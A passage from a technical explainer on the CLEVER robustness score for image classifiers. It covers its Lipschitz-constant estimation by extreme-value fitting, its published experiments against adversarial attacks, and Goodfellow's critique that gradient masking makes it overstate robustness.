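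In the ReLU example, the line from (0, 0) to (0, 0.6) has one kink, at x₂ = 0.5. The margin falls only after the kink, by 10 × 0.1 = 1. With R = 1, the ball includes the steep region, so L is about 10.01 and the bound allows a fall of about 6 over the same line. The bound guarantees a distance of 0.10, which is valid but far below 0.60.

### Why L is hard to find

Calculating one gradient is easy, but L is hard to compute because it is the largest gradient norm over infinitely many points. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) notes that computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is in general NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for every network. Under a common assumption about how long hard search problems take, even approximating it is intractable.

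A safe overestimate of how much the network can stretch a change takes little computation, since it is the product of the most that each layer can stretch one. But this product is often far too large to be useful. If each of ten layers can at most double the length of a change, the product is 1,024, even though one layer may shrink a change that the previous layer doubled. The bound on the distance can then be up to a thousand times too small.

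Sampling, by contrast, underestimates L unless a sample lands on the steepest point, because no sampled gradient norm can exceed L. Dividing the margin by an underestimate gives a distance larger than the one the proof guarantees, so sampling error alone always makes the network look more robust.

They can be large when the input has many coordinates. Suppose the ReLU margin above belongs to a classifier with 784 inputs but depends on only the first two. In two dimensions, about 20% of the ball of radius 1 lies in the steep region where x₂ is above 0.5, but in 784 dimensions the share is less than one part in 10⁵⁰. Half a million sampled points would all have a gradient norm of 0.5. Estimating L as 0.5 gives a supposed lower bound of 1/0.5 = 2, capped at 1, which is above the true minimal distance of 0.60.

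The example is artificial, since a trained network has many units that switch at many places, and random points will turn some of them on. But it shows that half a million samples are not guaranteed to be enough.

CLEVER samples gradient norms, which are more informative than the slopes Wood and Zhang sampled. As Weng and colleagues describe it, the 1996 method calculates the slope of the function between pairs of random points. This works well in one dimension, but in many dimensions the line between two random points is nearly at right angles to the gradient, so the slope along it is far below the steepest slope. For a linear function of 784 inputs, the typical l2 slope between two such points is about 1/√784, or 1/28, of the true Lipschitz constant, while a single gradient gives the constant exactly. When Weng and colleagues tried the slope method on neural networks, its supposed lower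 bounds were well above the distances that attacks had found.

### Estimating a maximum from smaller values

To correct for samples that miss the steepest place, CLEVER uses the Fisher-Tippett-Gnedenko theorem, which does for maxima roughly what the central limit theorem does for averages. Take many independent draws from one distribution and record the largest. If the distribution of that maximum, suitably shifted and stretched, settles down to a definite shape as the number of draws grows, the shape must belong to one of three families:

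- **Fréchet**, for quantities with no upper limit whose extreme values are relatively common.
- **Gumbel**, which covers the normal distribution, among others.
- **Reverse Weibull**, which has a finite upper end that no value can exceed.

For the reverse Weibull family, the probability that a maximum is at most y is

exp( −((a − y)/b)^c ) for y below a, and 1 from there on.

Here a is the upper limit, b sets how widely the maxima spread, and c sets the shape of the curve near the limit. CLEVER needs only a. If the draws are spread evenly between 0 and 5, the largest of 1,024 is on average about 0.005 below 5. Someone who didn't know the limit could estimate it from how a collection of such maxima is distributed near the top.

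Gradient norms within a ball can't exceed L, so Weng and colleagues concluded that the maxima of these norms should follow a distribution with a finite upper end. This points to the reverse Weibull family, and they used the distribution's upper end as the estimate of L.

The conclusion is plausible but doesn't strictly follow, because a finite limit rules out the Fréchet family but not the Gumbel family. If values close to the limit are rare enough, the maxima of a bounded quantity approach a Gumbel shape. One example is a quantity between 0 and 1 that exceeds y with probability exp(1 − 1/(1 − y)).

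ReLU networks raise another difficulty. Weng and colleagues prove in an appendix that the gradient norm of a ReLU network with one hidden layer takes only finitely many values. Each unit switches on or off at a flat boundary through the input space, and the gradient is constant within each region between boundaries. A network with two inputs and three units has at most seven regions, while one with 784 inputs and 100 units can have 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

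When a quantity takes its largest value with positive probability, the distribution of its maximum doesn't converge to any of the three shapes, because with enough draws the maximum equals that value. Suppose the steepest region fills 1% of the ball. Nearly every batch of 1,024 samples will hit it, so the batch maximum is already the true maximum and needs no extrapolation. If the region fills only a billionth of the ball, 512,000 samples have about a 0.05% chance of hitting it, and its steepness can't necessarily be inferred from the norms in other regions. The reverse Weibull curve is thus an approximation for these networks and should be judged by how well it works. Weng and colleagues tested how well it fitted their samples, and the test seldom rejected it.

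### The algorithm

For one input x, one rival class and a chosen norm, CLEVER runs as follows.

1. Calculate the margin g(x) from the scores before the softmax.
2. Draw 1,024 points at random, spread evenly over the ball of radius R around x.
3. At each point, compute the gradient of the margin by backpropagation and take its dual norm.
4. Keep the largest of the 1,024 norms and discard the rest.
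5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are 500 such maxima.
6. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 maxima by maximum likelihood, that is, choose the values of a, b and c that make the observed maxima most probable.
7. Divide the margin by the fitted upper end a. If the result is larger than R, return R.

Weng and colleagues used these two sample sizes, but a user can change them. The result is a targeted score, which estimates how far x is from being classified as that rival. The untargeted score is the smallest targeted score across all rival classes. Computing it requires repeating the procedure for every rival, because the second-highest-scoring class may not have the nearest boundary.

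Suppose the margin is 2 and the largest norm among the samples is 4. Dividing the margin by 4 would give a distance of 0.5. CLEVER instead divides by the upper end of the fitted distribution. If that is 5, the score is 2/5 = 0.4, which is more conservative, as it should be.

Suppose the true constant is 10, because a steep region fills so little of the ball that no sample landed in it. The proof then guarantees a distance of only 2/10 = 0.2, half the score. A change of size 0.3 might flip the decision, but it might not, because the guaranteed distance is usually below the minimal one. A score based on too small a constant can therefore still be a correct lower bound by luck, and we can't tell from the calculation whether it is.

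### How firmly do the samples fix the upper end?

The step from 4 to 5 in the example extrapolates beyond the observed values, and quite different upper ends can fit nearly the same data. A reverse Weibull distribution with a = 5, b = 2 and c = 9 matches the example. Under this distribution, half the batch maxima are below 3.08 and about one in 512 is above 4, which agrees with a largest value of 4 among 500 batches.

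A distribution with its upper end at 7 instead (b = 4.006, c = 19.42) is almost indistinguishable from it.

| | Upper end 5 | Upper end 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of maxima are below | 2.74 | 2.76 |
| 95% of maxima are below | 3.56 | 3.56 |
| Share of maxima above 4 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| CLEVER score for a margin of 2 | 0.40 | 0.29 |

The two cumulative curves never differ by more than about two percentage points. Weng and colleagues checked their fits with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the fitted curve and the data. With 500 maxima, the test usually rejects a curve only if the gap reaches about six points. Both curves would therefore normally pass on data from either distribution, even though one gives a score almost 40% higher. Maximum likelihood will give an estimate of the upper end, but a good fit to the bulk of the maxima doesn't confirm that estimate.

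In the example, c is high, so few maxima come near the upper end, which makes it especially hard to locate. When c is close to 1, as for evenly spread draws, many maxima lie just below the upper end and the estimate is much more reliable. The fitted value of c therefore helps show how far to trust a particular score.

### Cost and software

Weng and colleagues timed one batch of 1,024 samples on three ImageNet networks, using a single GTX 1080 Ti, a 2017 graphics card. Multiplying the batch time by 500 gives the time for one image and one target class.

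| Network | One batch | 500 batches | 50 batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 2.9 s | 24 min | 2.4 min |
| ResNet-50 | 5.0 s | 42 min | 4.2 min |
| Inception-v3 | 8.9 s | 74 min | 7.4 min |

An untargeted score on ImageNet involves 999 rival classes. Running the full procedure separately for each would take about 51 days for a single image on Inception-v3. Weng and colleagues calculated untargeted scores only for MNIST and CIFAR-10, where each image has nine rival classes. On ImageNet they used three target classes for each of 100 images: the least likely class, a random one and the runner-up.

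These times make CLEVER feasible where exact verification was not, but it still takes much more computation than an attack. The 500 batches require 512,000 gradients per target class, while the fast minimum-norm attack usually gets close to its final distance in fewer than 100 queries.

Weng and colleagues compared scores from 50, 100, 250 and 500 batches and found that 50 or 100 were usually enough for a reasonable estimate. They suggest starting with a small number and doubling it until the score no longer changes much. This is a sensible check on random variation, but it can't detect a steep region that all the samples miss. In the 784-input example above, the score would stay at 1 as the number of batches doubled.

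*Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* documents an implementation of CLEVER with separate functions for targeted and untargeted scores. The user chooses the norm, the radius, the number of batches and the number of samples in each batch. Different choices can give different scores for the same network and image, so anyone reporting a score should include these settings.

The manual describes the targeted score as constructed so that no smaller change can produce the target class. That would be true if the fitted upper end were at least as large as the true constant, but the algorithm doesn't ensure this. Luo and colleagues more carefully describe the approach as scalable and often tight in practice, but without a formal certificate.

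The same software offers loss sensitivity, a simpler measure that uses no attack. It averages the norm of the training loss's gradient over the test inputs. Each gradient is computed only at the input itself, so a network whose loss is flat at the test images but steep just beside them scores well. CLEVER addresses that weakness by sampling gradients in a ball around the input, which requires several hundred thousand extra gradients.

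### The second-order version

In October 2018, Weng and most of the same collaborators proposed a version of the score that uses curvature. The original bound uses the largest gradient in the ball for the whole path, although the gradient at the input is known exactly. The second-order bound uses the size of that gradient and makes a worst-case assumption only about how quickly the gradient can change.

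Let γ be the margin at the input, b the norm of its gradient there, and a the largest norm of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, anywhere in the ball. (These letters have nothing to do with the Weibull parameters.) Then

g(x + δ) ≥ γ − b‖δ‖ − ½a‖δ‖².

Setting the right-hand side to zero and solving for the size of the change gives the bound

( −b + √(b² + 2aγ) ) / a,

again capped at R. To estimate a, the method samples points in the ball, computes the Hessian's norm at each, and fits a reverse Weibull distribution to the batch maxima as before.

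On the elliptical margin the improvement is large. The margin is 1, the gradient at (1, 1) has length √68, or about 8.25, and the Hessian's norm is 8 everywhere. The bound is

(−8.25 + √(68 + 16)) / 8 ≈ 0.115,

which is closer to the true distance of 0.129 than any bound in the earlier table. It also stays at 0.115 when the radius is 5, where the first-order bound had dropped to 0.021. The ellipse is an ideal case, however, because its curvature is the same everywhere. A network whose gradient changes abruptly somewhere in the ball has a very large a, and its second-order bound can be the worse of the two.

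The method applies to fewer cases than the original. It needs activation functions with second derivatives, such as tanh, so it can't be used on ReLU networks. Weng, Zhang and colleagues also applied it only in l2, where a standard iterative procedure calculates the Hessian's norm efficiently.

They tested both versions on a seven-layer CIFAR network with tanh activations and 72.6% accuracy, using 100 batches of 200 samples. The table gives the average scores and, for comparison, the average distance found by the Carlini-Wagner attack.

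| Target class | First-order score | Second-order score | Images with a higher second-order score | Carlini-Wagner distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runner-up | 0.024 | 0.026 | 82% | 0.101 |
| Random | 0.049 | 0.036 | 24% | 0.264 |
| Least likely | 0.057 | 0.051 | 46% | 0.310 |

The second-order version improved on the original mainly for the runner-up class, where the scores that rose did so by an average of 58%. For random targets, it usually gave lower scores. This is probably because the runner-up's boundary is the closest of the three. The curvature term grows with the square of the change, so a pessimistic value for *a* lowers the score less over a short distance.

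Weng and colleagues took a higher score as a sign that the second-order estimate was probably more accurate on those images. That would be right if the constants were exact, because the higher of two valid lower bounds is always closer to the true minimum distance. But when the constants are estimated from samples, a score can also be higher because the samples missed the strongest curvature. All the average scores were below the attack's average distances, by a factor of about four to seven, which is consistent with either explanation. Weng and colleagues also extended the score to networks with input transformations that have no usable gradient, in reply to Ian Goodfellow's objection about gradient masking.

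## Did CLEVER's own experiments show that it stays below the true distance?

The experiments only partly showed that CLEVER stays below the true distance. Weng and colleagues, who introduced the score, compared it with the distances that two attacks found on 11 networks. Most average scores were below the attack distances, as a lower bound should be, but a few were above, and on one ImageNet network up to a quarter of the individual scores were too. An attack's distance is an upper bound on the true minimal distance, so any score above it is not a valid lower bound. A score below it may still be too high, because the true minimal distance can be smaller than the one the attack found.

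Eight of the 11 networks classify MNIST or CIFAR-10 images, with four for each dataset. Each group of four has a network with a single hidden layer, a seven-layer convolutional network, and two versions of that convolutional network with a defence, one with defensive distillation and one with bounded ReLU (both explained below). The other three are the ImageNet networks Inception-v3, ResNet-50 and MobileNet. None of the 11 was adversarially trained, although one argument for an attack-independent score was that familiar attacks overstate the robustness of adversarially trained networks.

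Weng and colleagues used the Carlini-Wagner attack, which minimises l2 distance, and the iterative fast gradient sign method (I-FGSM), which repeatedly moves every pixel by the same amount and suits l-infinity distance. For I-FGSM, they tried eight sizes on each image and kept the smallest successful change. They skipped images the network already misclassified. Both attacks succeeded on all the others, so failed attacks don't distort the averages.

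### Scores below the attack distances

The l2 results for changes to any wrong class, averaged over 100 images per dataset, all came out as they should.

| Network | Carlini-Wagner distance | CLEVER score | Score as share of distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 1.113 | 0.819 | 74% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 1.500 | 0.721 | 48% |
| MNIST, distilled | 1.548 | 0.865 | 56% |
| MNIST, bounded ReLU | 1.337 | 0.833 | 62% |
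| CIFAR-10, one hidden layer | 0.253 | 0.219 | 87% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.195 | 0.072 | 37% |
| CIFAR-10, distilled | 0.285 | 0.130 | 46% |
| CIFAR-10, bounded ReLU | 0.159 | 0.045 | 28% |

In l-infinity the scores were also below the attack distances on all eight networks, by a factor of at least three.

For targeted changes, each network has three average CLEVER scores per norm, for the least likely class, a random class and the runner-up. In l2, 28 of these 33 averages were below the Carlini-Wagner distance. In l-infinity, 32 of 33 were below the distances from both attacks. Wood and Zhang's older slope method did far worse, with l2 estimates above the Carlini-Wagner distance in all 24 comparisons on the smaller networks. For the convolutional CIFAR-10 network and the least likely class, it estimated 2.63, while the attack succeeded at a distance of 0.84 and CLEVER gave 0.16.

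Weng and colleagues also checked individual ImageNet images, 100 for each type of target. On MobileNet and ResNet-50, at least 96% of the l2 scores were below the Carlini-Wagner distance for every type of target. None of the l-infinity scores on the three networks were above either attack's distance.

A score far below the attack distance can mean that the bound is loose or that the attack is weak. Weng and colleagues suggested treating a large gap as a hint that a better attack might exist. For the undefended convolutional networks, a loose bound seems more likely. On another undefended MNIST network, the later attack FAB found a mean distance only 1% shorter than Carlini-Wagner's, whereas the CLEVER score in the table is less than half the attack distance.

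### Scores above the attack distances

The same targeted results contain five l2 averages that are too high.

| Network | Target class | CLEVER score | Carlini-Wagner distance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one hidden layer | Runner-up | 0.599 | 0.262 | 2.3 |
| MNIST, bounded ReLU | Least likely | 3.312 | 2.349 | 1.4 |
| MNIST, bounded ReLU | Random | 2.565 | 1.923 | 1.3 |
| MNIST, one hidden layer | Runner-up | 1.383 | 1.128 | 1.2 |
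| MNIST, bounded ReLU | Runner-up | 1.583 | 1.404 | 1.1 |

Only one l-infinity average is too high. For the first network in this table, again with the runner-up class, CLEVER averages 0.014 and I-FGSM averages 0.013.

If the average score is above the average distance on the same images, the score must be too high for at least one of them. We can't tell how many, because Weng and colleagues counted individual errors only for the ImageNet networks, where no average score is above the average distance.

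An average score below the average attack distance doesn't show that the score is below it on every image. On Inception-v3, the average l2 scores were 17% to 22% below the average Carlini-Wagner distances. Yet the score exceeded the attack distance on 25% of images for the least likely class, 23% for a random class and 15% for the runner-up. Weng and colleagues replied that the excess was fairly small. That is a reasonable defence of CLEVER as a rough estimate, but if a score used as a lower bound is even slightly above the attack distance, a change that has already fooled the network would be counted as safe. Of the three ImageNet networks, Inception-v3 had the average scores closest to the attack distances, but also by far the most images on which the score was too high.

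These error rates are lower bounds, because the comparison counts a score as correct if it lies between the true minimum distance and the attack's distance, even though such a score is too high. The Carlini-Wagner attack did not always come close to the minimum. On the distilled CIFAR-10 network, it needed an average l2 change of 2.065 to reach the least likely class, while I-FGSM, which doesn't try to minimise l2, needed 1.540.

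Weng and colleagues also concluded that the Carlini-Wagner attack was nearly optimal, because most ImageNet scores were only slightly below the distance it found. This would follow if the scores were known to be valid lower bounds, since the true minimum would then lie in the narrow gap between the score and the attack's distance. But the comparison was supposed to test whether the scores were valid lower bounds.

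The results for the two networks with one hidden layer call for some caution. On CIFAR-10, the average Carlini-Wagner distance falls from 1.123 for the least likely class to 0.262 for the runner-up, while the average CLEVER score only falls from 0.620 to 0.599. The untargeted CLEVER score, which is the smallest over all nine rival classes, averages just 0.219. The attack's untargeted average is 0.253, close to its average for the runner-up, so the runner-up is usually the nearest class or close to it. Weng and colleagues don't comment on this pattern. A mix-up of target classes in the CLEVER runs could have produced it, but the averages aren't enough to tell. The bounded-ReLU network is stronger evidence against the score, because its scores do fall from the least likely class to the runner-up and are too high for all three target classes.

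### Does the score rank networks as the attacks do?

A valid lower bound can still rank networks wrongly if it is looser for some than for others. In the table of untargeted results, the score ranges from 28% to 87% of the attack distance, which is wide enough to allow such errors.

Among the four MNIST networks, the plain convolutional network ranks second in robustness by Carlini-Wagner distance but last by CLEVER. Its Carlini-Wagner distance is 35% larger than that of the network with a single hidden layer, but its CLEVER score is 12% lower. For the four CIFAR-10 networks, the two rankings differ only in the order of the top two. Over both datasets, the two measures agree on the order of 9 of the 12 pairs of networks trained on the same dataset.

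On ImageNet they agree on four of nine pairs, counting each type of target separately. For random targets the order is completely reversed.

| Random target, l2 | Carlini-Wagner distance | CLEVER score |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.647 | 0.299 |
| MobileNet | 0.603 | 0.439 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.595 | 0.466 |

The attack distances differ by less than 9%, so with 100 images their order is also uncertain. The two measures differ more in the size of the gaps between networks. By CLEVER score, Inception-v3 is 56% more robust than ResNet-50, and the attack results for random targets don't support that. ResNet-50 also has the lowest CLEVER score for the other two types of target, but never the lowest attack distance.

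Someone choosing among these networks would often get a different answer from CLEVER than from the attack. These comparisons don't show which order is right, because the attack distances are only upper bounds on the true distances.

### Two defences that raised the score

Defensive distillation trains two networks of the same design. The first network's softmax divides every score by a constant, the temperature, which spreads the probabilities more evenly over the classes. The second network trains at the same temperature to reproduce those probabilities instead of the usual hard labels. Setting its temperature back to 1 for use makes the scores so large that the softmax saturates and the gradient of the training loss almost vanishes.

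Attacks that follow this gradient make slow progress, which is probably why I-FGSM needed 250 iterations on the distilled CIFAR-10 network and 500 on the distilled MNIST network, instead of the usual 50, to succeed on every image. Carlini and Wagner had already broken the defence with the attack used as the benchmark here. Their attack works on the scores before the softmax, where the gradient doesn't vanish.

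Weng and colleagues nevertheless concluded from the higher CLEVER scores that distillation had made the networks more resilient. The table compares both defences with the undefended convolutional network, using average l2 results.

| Defence | Change in Carlini-Wagner distance | Change in CLEVER score |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation, MNIST, any wrong class | +3% | +20% |
| Distillation, MNIST, runner-up | +3% | +35% |
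| Distillation, CIFAR-10, any wrong class | +46% | +81% |
| Distillation, CIFAR-10, runner-up | +57% | +79% |
| Bounded ReLU, MNIST, any wrong class | −11% | +16% |
| Bounded ReLU, MNIST, runner-up | −7% | +60% |
| Bounded ReLU, CIFAR-10, any wrong class | −18% | −38% |
| Bounded ReLU, CIFAR-10, runner-up | −19% | −58% |

For distillation, CLEVER's results conflict only partly with Carlini and Wagner's. Their attack still fools the distilled CIFAR-10 network on every image, with an average change of 0.285, so the defence isn't as secure as promised. But the changes are about 50% larger than on the undefended network, so distillation may have moved the boundary slightly farther away. The saturated softmax can't explain the higher CLEVER scores, because CLEVER, like the attack, uses the network's outputs before the softmax, and it doesn't depend on their scale. On MNIST, however, the attack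 found almost no improvement from distillation, while CLEVER showed one of 20% to 35%.

CLEVER fails more clearly on bounded ReLU, a defence that replaces the usual ReLU with a unit whose output stops rising at a fixed ceiling. On CIFAR-10, the attack's l2 distance and the CLEVER score both fell, and Weng and colleagues called the defence ineffective there. On MNIST, the attack needed smaller l2 changes than on the undefended network for every type of target, but CLEVER rose each time. For the least likely class, it rose by 163% and exceeded the attack's distance. Weng and colleagues counted the MNIST result as evidence that the defence works, but a score above a known adversarial distance can't be evidence of greater robustness.

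One possible cause, which they don't discuss, is that a bounded unit has zero gradient above its ceiling as well as below zero. More of the network's units could therefore have zero gradient at random points than at points on the way to the nearest adversarial example. The bounded-ReLU MNIST network was also the one exception to their finding that a few batches are enough. Its score still changed noticeably as they added batches, and they recommended a larger sample for it.

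### What a good fit can't show

Weng and colleagues took their good Kolmogorov-Smirnov test results as support for using the fitted curve's upper end as the local Lipschitz constant. But the pass rate is about the same for networks where the score fails as for those where it works.

| Network and target, l2 | Fits that pass the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test | Comparison with Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|
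| MobileNet, least likely | 100% | 4% of scores too high |
| ResNet-50, least likely | 99% | 4% of scores too high |
| Inception-v3, least likely | 100% | 25% of scores too high |
| CIFAR-10, one hidden layer, runner-up | 100% | Average score 2.3 times the distance |
| MNIST, bounded ReLU, least likely | 93.3% | Average score 1.4 times the distance |

Only the last network stands out, and a pass rate of 93% would hardly alarm anyone.

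Whenever a score exceeds an attack's distance, the attack also proves that the estimated constant is too small. Suppose the margin is 2 and CLEVER estimates the constant as 4, which gives a score of 0.5. If an attack succeeds at a distance of 0.4, the margin has fallen by at least 2 over a path of that length, so the gradient norm is at least 2/0.4 = 5 somewhere on the path. The fitted upper end can't be lower than the largest sampled maximum, so every sampled gradient norm was also below 5. Weng and colleagues don't make this argument, but it follows from the proof behind their bound. It applies to the 25 Inception-v3 images in the table, and the fit passed on all of them.

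The pass rates are also suspiciously high. At the 5% level that Weng and colleagues used, a properly calibrated test rejects about one in twenty correct fits by chance, but theirs rejected none on several networks. This is probably because they fitted the curve's three parameters to the same maxima they used in the test, which pulls the curve towards the data. Statisticians use stricter thresholds in this situation. For a normal distribution with a fitted mean and spread, a sample of 500 should fail when the largest gap between curve and data reaches about four percentage points, instead of the usual six. Weng and colleagues mention no such correction. The pass rates suggest that it would matter for their results, but the published tables don't contain enough data to recompute the tests.

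Even a stricter threshold wouldn't confirm the upper end, because the two curves in the earlier example, with upper ends of 5 and 7, would usually pass at four points too.

The theorem behind the fit doesn't strictly apply to ReLU networks with one hidden layer, because their gradient norms take only finitely many values. The same reasoning extends to deeper ReLU networks, since they too are linear within each region. That would include nine of the 11 networks. The other two have one hidden layer and use softplus, a smooth version of ReLU. Their gradients vary continuously, and the networks satisfy the conditions of Hein and Andriushchenko's original proof. Unless the odd pattern in their scores is an error, CLEVER overshoots on them too, so the finite number of gradient norms can't be the whole explanation.

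### Where the random points land

A more general explanation is that the samples lie much farther from the image than the adversarial examples do. In high dimensions, almost all of a ball's volume is near its surface. The share of a ball of radius 5 that lies within distance r of its centre is (r/5)ⁿ, where n is the number of inputs. On MNIST, n is 784, and the share within 4.9 is about one in eight million. A full run of 512,000 points will therefore usually contain none closer than 4.9 to the image. The adversarial examples that the Carlini-Wagner attack found on MNIST had average distances between 1.1 and 2.6. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the samples are even more concentrated near the surface, and the adversarial examples are closer to the image.

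In effect, CLEVER measures gradients on noisy copies of the image. At a distance of 5, the noise on an MNIST digit is about 0.18 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. CLEVER's estimate of the steepest slope is high enough if the network is at least as steep at these noisy points as it is between the image and the decision boundary. If the steepest slopes are close to the image, the estimate is too low, which makes the score too high. This could explain why the scores exceed the true distance, but Weng and colleagues don't report how gradient norms vary with distance.

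Nor do the random points explore the particular direction an attack would take. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, state the relevant bound: the probability that a random direction in n dimensions has a cosine of at least t, in absolute value, with a fixed direction is at most

2·exp(−c·n·t²),

where c is a constant. The typical cosine is about 1/√n. A random point at distance 5 on MNIST has therefore moved only about 0.18 along the direction to the nearest adversarial example, and nearly all of its 5 units in other directions.

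In l-infinity, the sampling ball of radius 5 lets each pixel value change by up to 5 in either direction, although valid values span a range of only 1. Each sampled value has a one in ten chance of being valid, and it is practically impossible for all 784 to be valid at once. The published algorithm has no step that keeps the samples within the valid range. The l-infinity scores rarely exceeded the attack distances, but they were computed from gradients at points that aren't valid images.

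A smaller radius would bring the samples closer to the image but would also lower the cap on the score. Weng and colleagues reported results only for a radius of 5.

### Comparisons from 2026

Recent work has mostly tested whether CLEVER ranks models in the same order as attacks do, which is an easier test than whether it stays below the true distance. In *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) ranked image classifiers by their accuracy under 50 steps of PGD at a fixed radius, then counted how many pairs of models CLEVER put in the same order. They used three pools of 13, 14 and 7 models, with the pool of 7 made up of vision-language models used as classifiers. They used ten images at a time, drawn from two public collections of faces and places unrelated to the models' ImageNet task.

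CLEVER agreed with the attack on 81.3% of pairs of models on average, where random guessing would give about 50%. At that rate, it would order about 17 of the 91 pairs in a pool of 14 models differently from the attack. An estimate that treats the network as linear agreed on 79.4%, so sampling many gradients added only about two percentage points. Wang and colleagues' method, which compares the outlines in an image with the outlines in its gradient, agreed on about 87%. On five models that answer questions about images in free text, CLEVER agreed on 43%. That result depends on how Wang and colleagues adapted the score, because it requires a margin between classes, which these models don't have.

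The 81.3% agreement comes from a reduced version of the 2018 procedure. Wang and colleagues report that CLEVER took four minutes to rank 14 models on ten images each, or less than two seconds per image for each model. Even on a current graphics card, that is enough time to compute only a small fraction of the original 512,000 gradients. The unrelated images may also have lowered the agreement. The reference is accuracy at one radius, so the result can't show whether any score exceeded an attack's distance.

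Other recent papers use the name for different quantities. Zhang and colleagues compared "CLEVER" with two attacks on four CIFAR-10 networks and found that it ranked five of six pairs the same way as Carlini-Wagner's results. But their version uses a gradient norm without dividing the margin by it, so higher values mean less robustness. One of their tables also lists a change from 0.02 to 2.02 as a reduction of 43%, so the figures need checking before use. *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?* (2026) introduces Quad-CLEVER to predict how much computation an attack will need, and expressly doesn't present it as a certified distance. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) departs furthest from the original, defining its "CLEVER score" as the average l2 distance between 100 samples of the same class. This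 score involves neither a margin nor a gradient, so it can't bound any adversarial distance.

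## How can gradient masking make CLEVER report robustness that is not there?

CLEVER divides a network's margin by the steepest gradient it estimates from random samples. Gradient masking can make the sampled gradients much smaller than those on the way to the nearest adversarial example, in which case CLEVER overstates robustness. Goodfellow raised this objection in April 2018 in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, and Weng and colleagues published their reply that October.

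Goodfellow agreed that attacks give only an upper bound on the minimal distance and that a security guarantee needs a lower bound. But he argued that CLEVER doesn't provide one either, because "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". Weng and colleagues also describe the score as an estimate, so the disagreement is about how badly masking can distort it and whether the user would notice.

### A staircase in front of a fragile network

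Goodfellow took a network g that is easy to fool, such as an ordinary network without defences, and put a rounding function h in front of it. The new network is f(x) = g(h(x)), where

h(x) = ceil(cx) / c

for each coordinate. Here ceil rounds up to a whole number, and c is the number of steps between 0 and 1. With c = 255, every value above 127/255 and up to 128/255 becomes 128/255, so a graph of h looks like a staircase.

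Within a step, a small change in the input doesn't change the output, so the gradient of f is zero everywhere except at the edges of the steps, where a random point has zero probability of landing. All 512,000 gradients in a full CLEVER run would therefore be zero. Dividing the margin by a Lipschitz constant of zero gives infinity, which the cap reduces to the sampling radius, which was 5 in the 2018 experiments. On the CIFAR-10 networks in those experiments, attacks that accepted any wrong class succeeded at average l2 distances below 0.3.

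The staircase doesn't make the network harder to fool. Images stored with 8 bits per colour value already lie on the levels of the staircase, so h leaves them unchanged. Any 8-bit image that fools g therefore also fools f.

Goodfellow acknowledged a flaw in this example. CLEVER is meant only for Lipschitz-continuous functions, whose rate of change is bounded, but a staircase function has jumps. He therefore replaced each jump with a steep ramp, which makes the function continuous with a large but finite slope. CLEVER then measures a nonzero gradient only if a sample lands on a ramp. For any fixed number of samples, narrowing the ramps can make the probability of this arbitrarily small.

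### How narrow the ramps must be

Goodfellow didn't work out how narrow the ramps have to be in practice. The calculation below appears neither in his paper nor in the reply. It uses the settings that Weng and colleagues chose, 500 batches of 1,024 points, and CIFAR-10 images with 3,072 coordinates. A full run then samples

500 × 1,024 × 3,072 ≈ 1.57 billion

coordinates. At a radius of 5, the sampling noise typically moves a coordinate by about 23 steps, so its position within a step is practically random. If ramps take up a share s of each step, about 1.57 billion × s of the sampled coordinates land on one. The chance that none does is e raised to minus that number.

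| Ramp's share of a step | Expected coordinates on a ramp | Chance that CLEVER misses every ramp |
|---|---|---|
| 1/5 | 315 million | practically 0 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1,573 | practically 0 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1.6 | 21% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.16 | 85% |
| 10⁻¹¹ | 0.016 | 98% |

The ramps in Goodfellow's illustration take up a fifth of each step, so CLEVER would sample them. At every sampled point, about 614 coordinates would be on a ramp, where h rises five times as fast as a straight line would. The typical gradient norm would be about √5, or 2.2, times that of g, so the score would fall by more than half. If the ramps took up a millionth of each step, nearly every batch would include a few coordinates on a slope of a million, and the score would be close to zero. CLEVER is likely to miss all the ramps, and return 5, only if they take up less than about a billionth of each step.

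Most networks use 32-bit arithmetic, which is too coarse for ramps that narrow. A ramp of 10⁻¹⁰ of a step is about 4 × 10⁻¹³ wide, while neighbouring 32-bit numbers between 0.5 and 1 are 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, about 150,000 times as far. The ramp therefore almost never contains a 32-bit number, so it becomes a jump again. In 64-bit arithmetic, a few thousand numbers would fit on the ramp and the example would work as Goodfellow described, but people rarely run image classifiers at that precision.

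Goodfellow noted that the staircase could go anywhere in the network. The margin depends on only two class scores, so applying the staircase to those would mean that a full run samples about a million values instead of 1.57 billion. The ramps could then be about 1,500 times wider and the samples would still miss them. With steps of 1/255 and scores of around 10, even these wider ramps would be too narrow for 32-bit numbers. The example therefore proves that CLEVER can fail on a Lipschitz-continuous function, but whether this matters in practice depends on the effects of finite-precision arithmetic.

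### Rounding errors and silent failure

A digital computer rounds every result to a finite number of bits. Goodfellow argued that every function it computes therefore either stays constant or changes only in jumps, so no real program can satisfy the conditions of CLEVER's theory.

His more specific example was the sigmoid unit, which maps its input to the range from 0 to 1. When the input is far from zero, the unit saturates, so its output hardly changes. At an input of 20, the true slope is about 2 × 10⁻⁹. In 32-bit arithmetic the output rounds to exactly 1, and software that computes the slope as output × (1 − output) gets zero. This rounding makes little difference because the exact slope is also tiny. CLEVER can overestimate robustness when a very sharp unit is saturated at nearly all the sampled points and changes abruptly between them. Goodfellow cited a 2017 comment by Brendel and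 Bethge as evidence that saturated sigmoids had already interfered with tests based on attacks.

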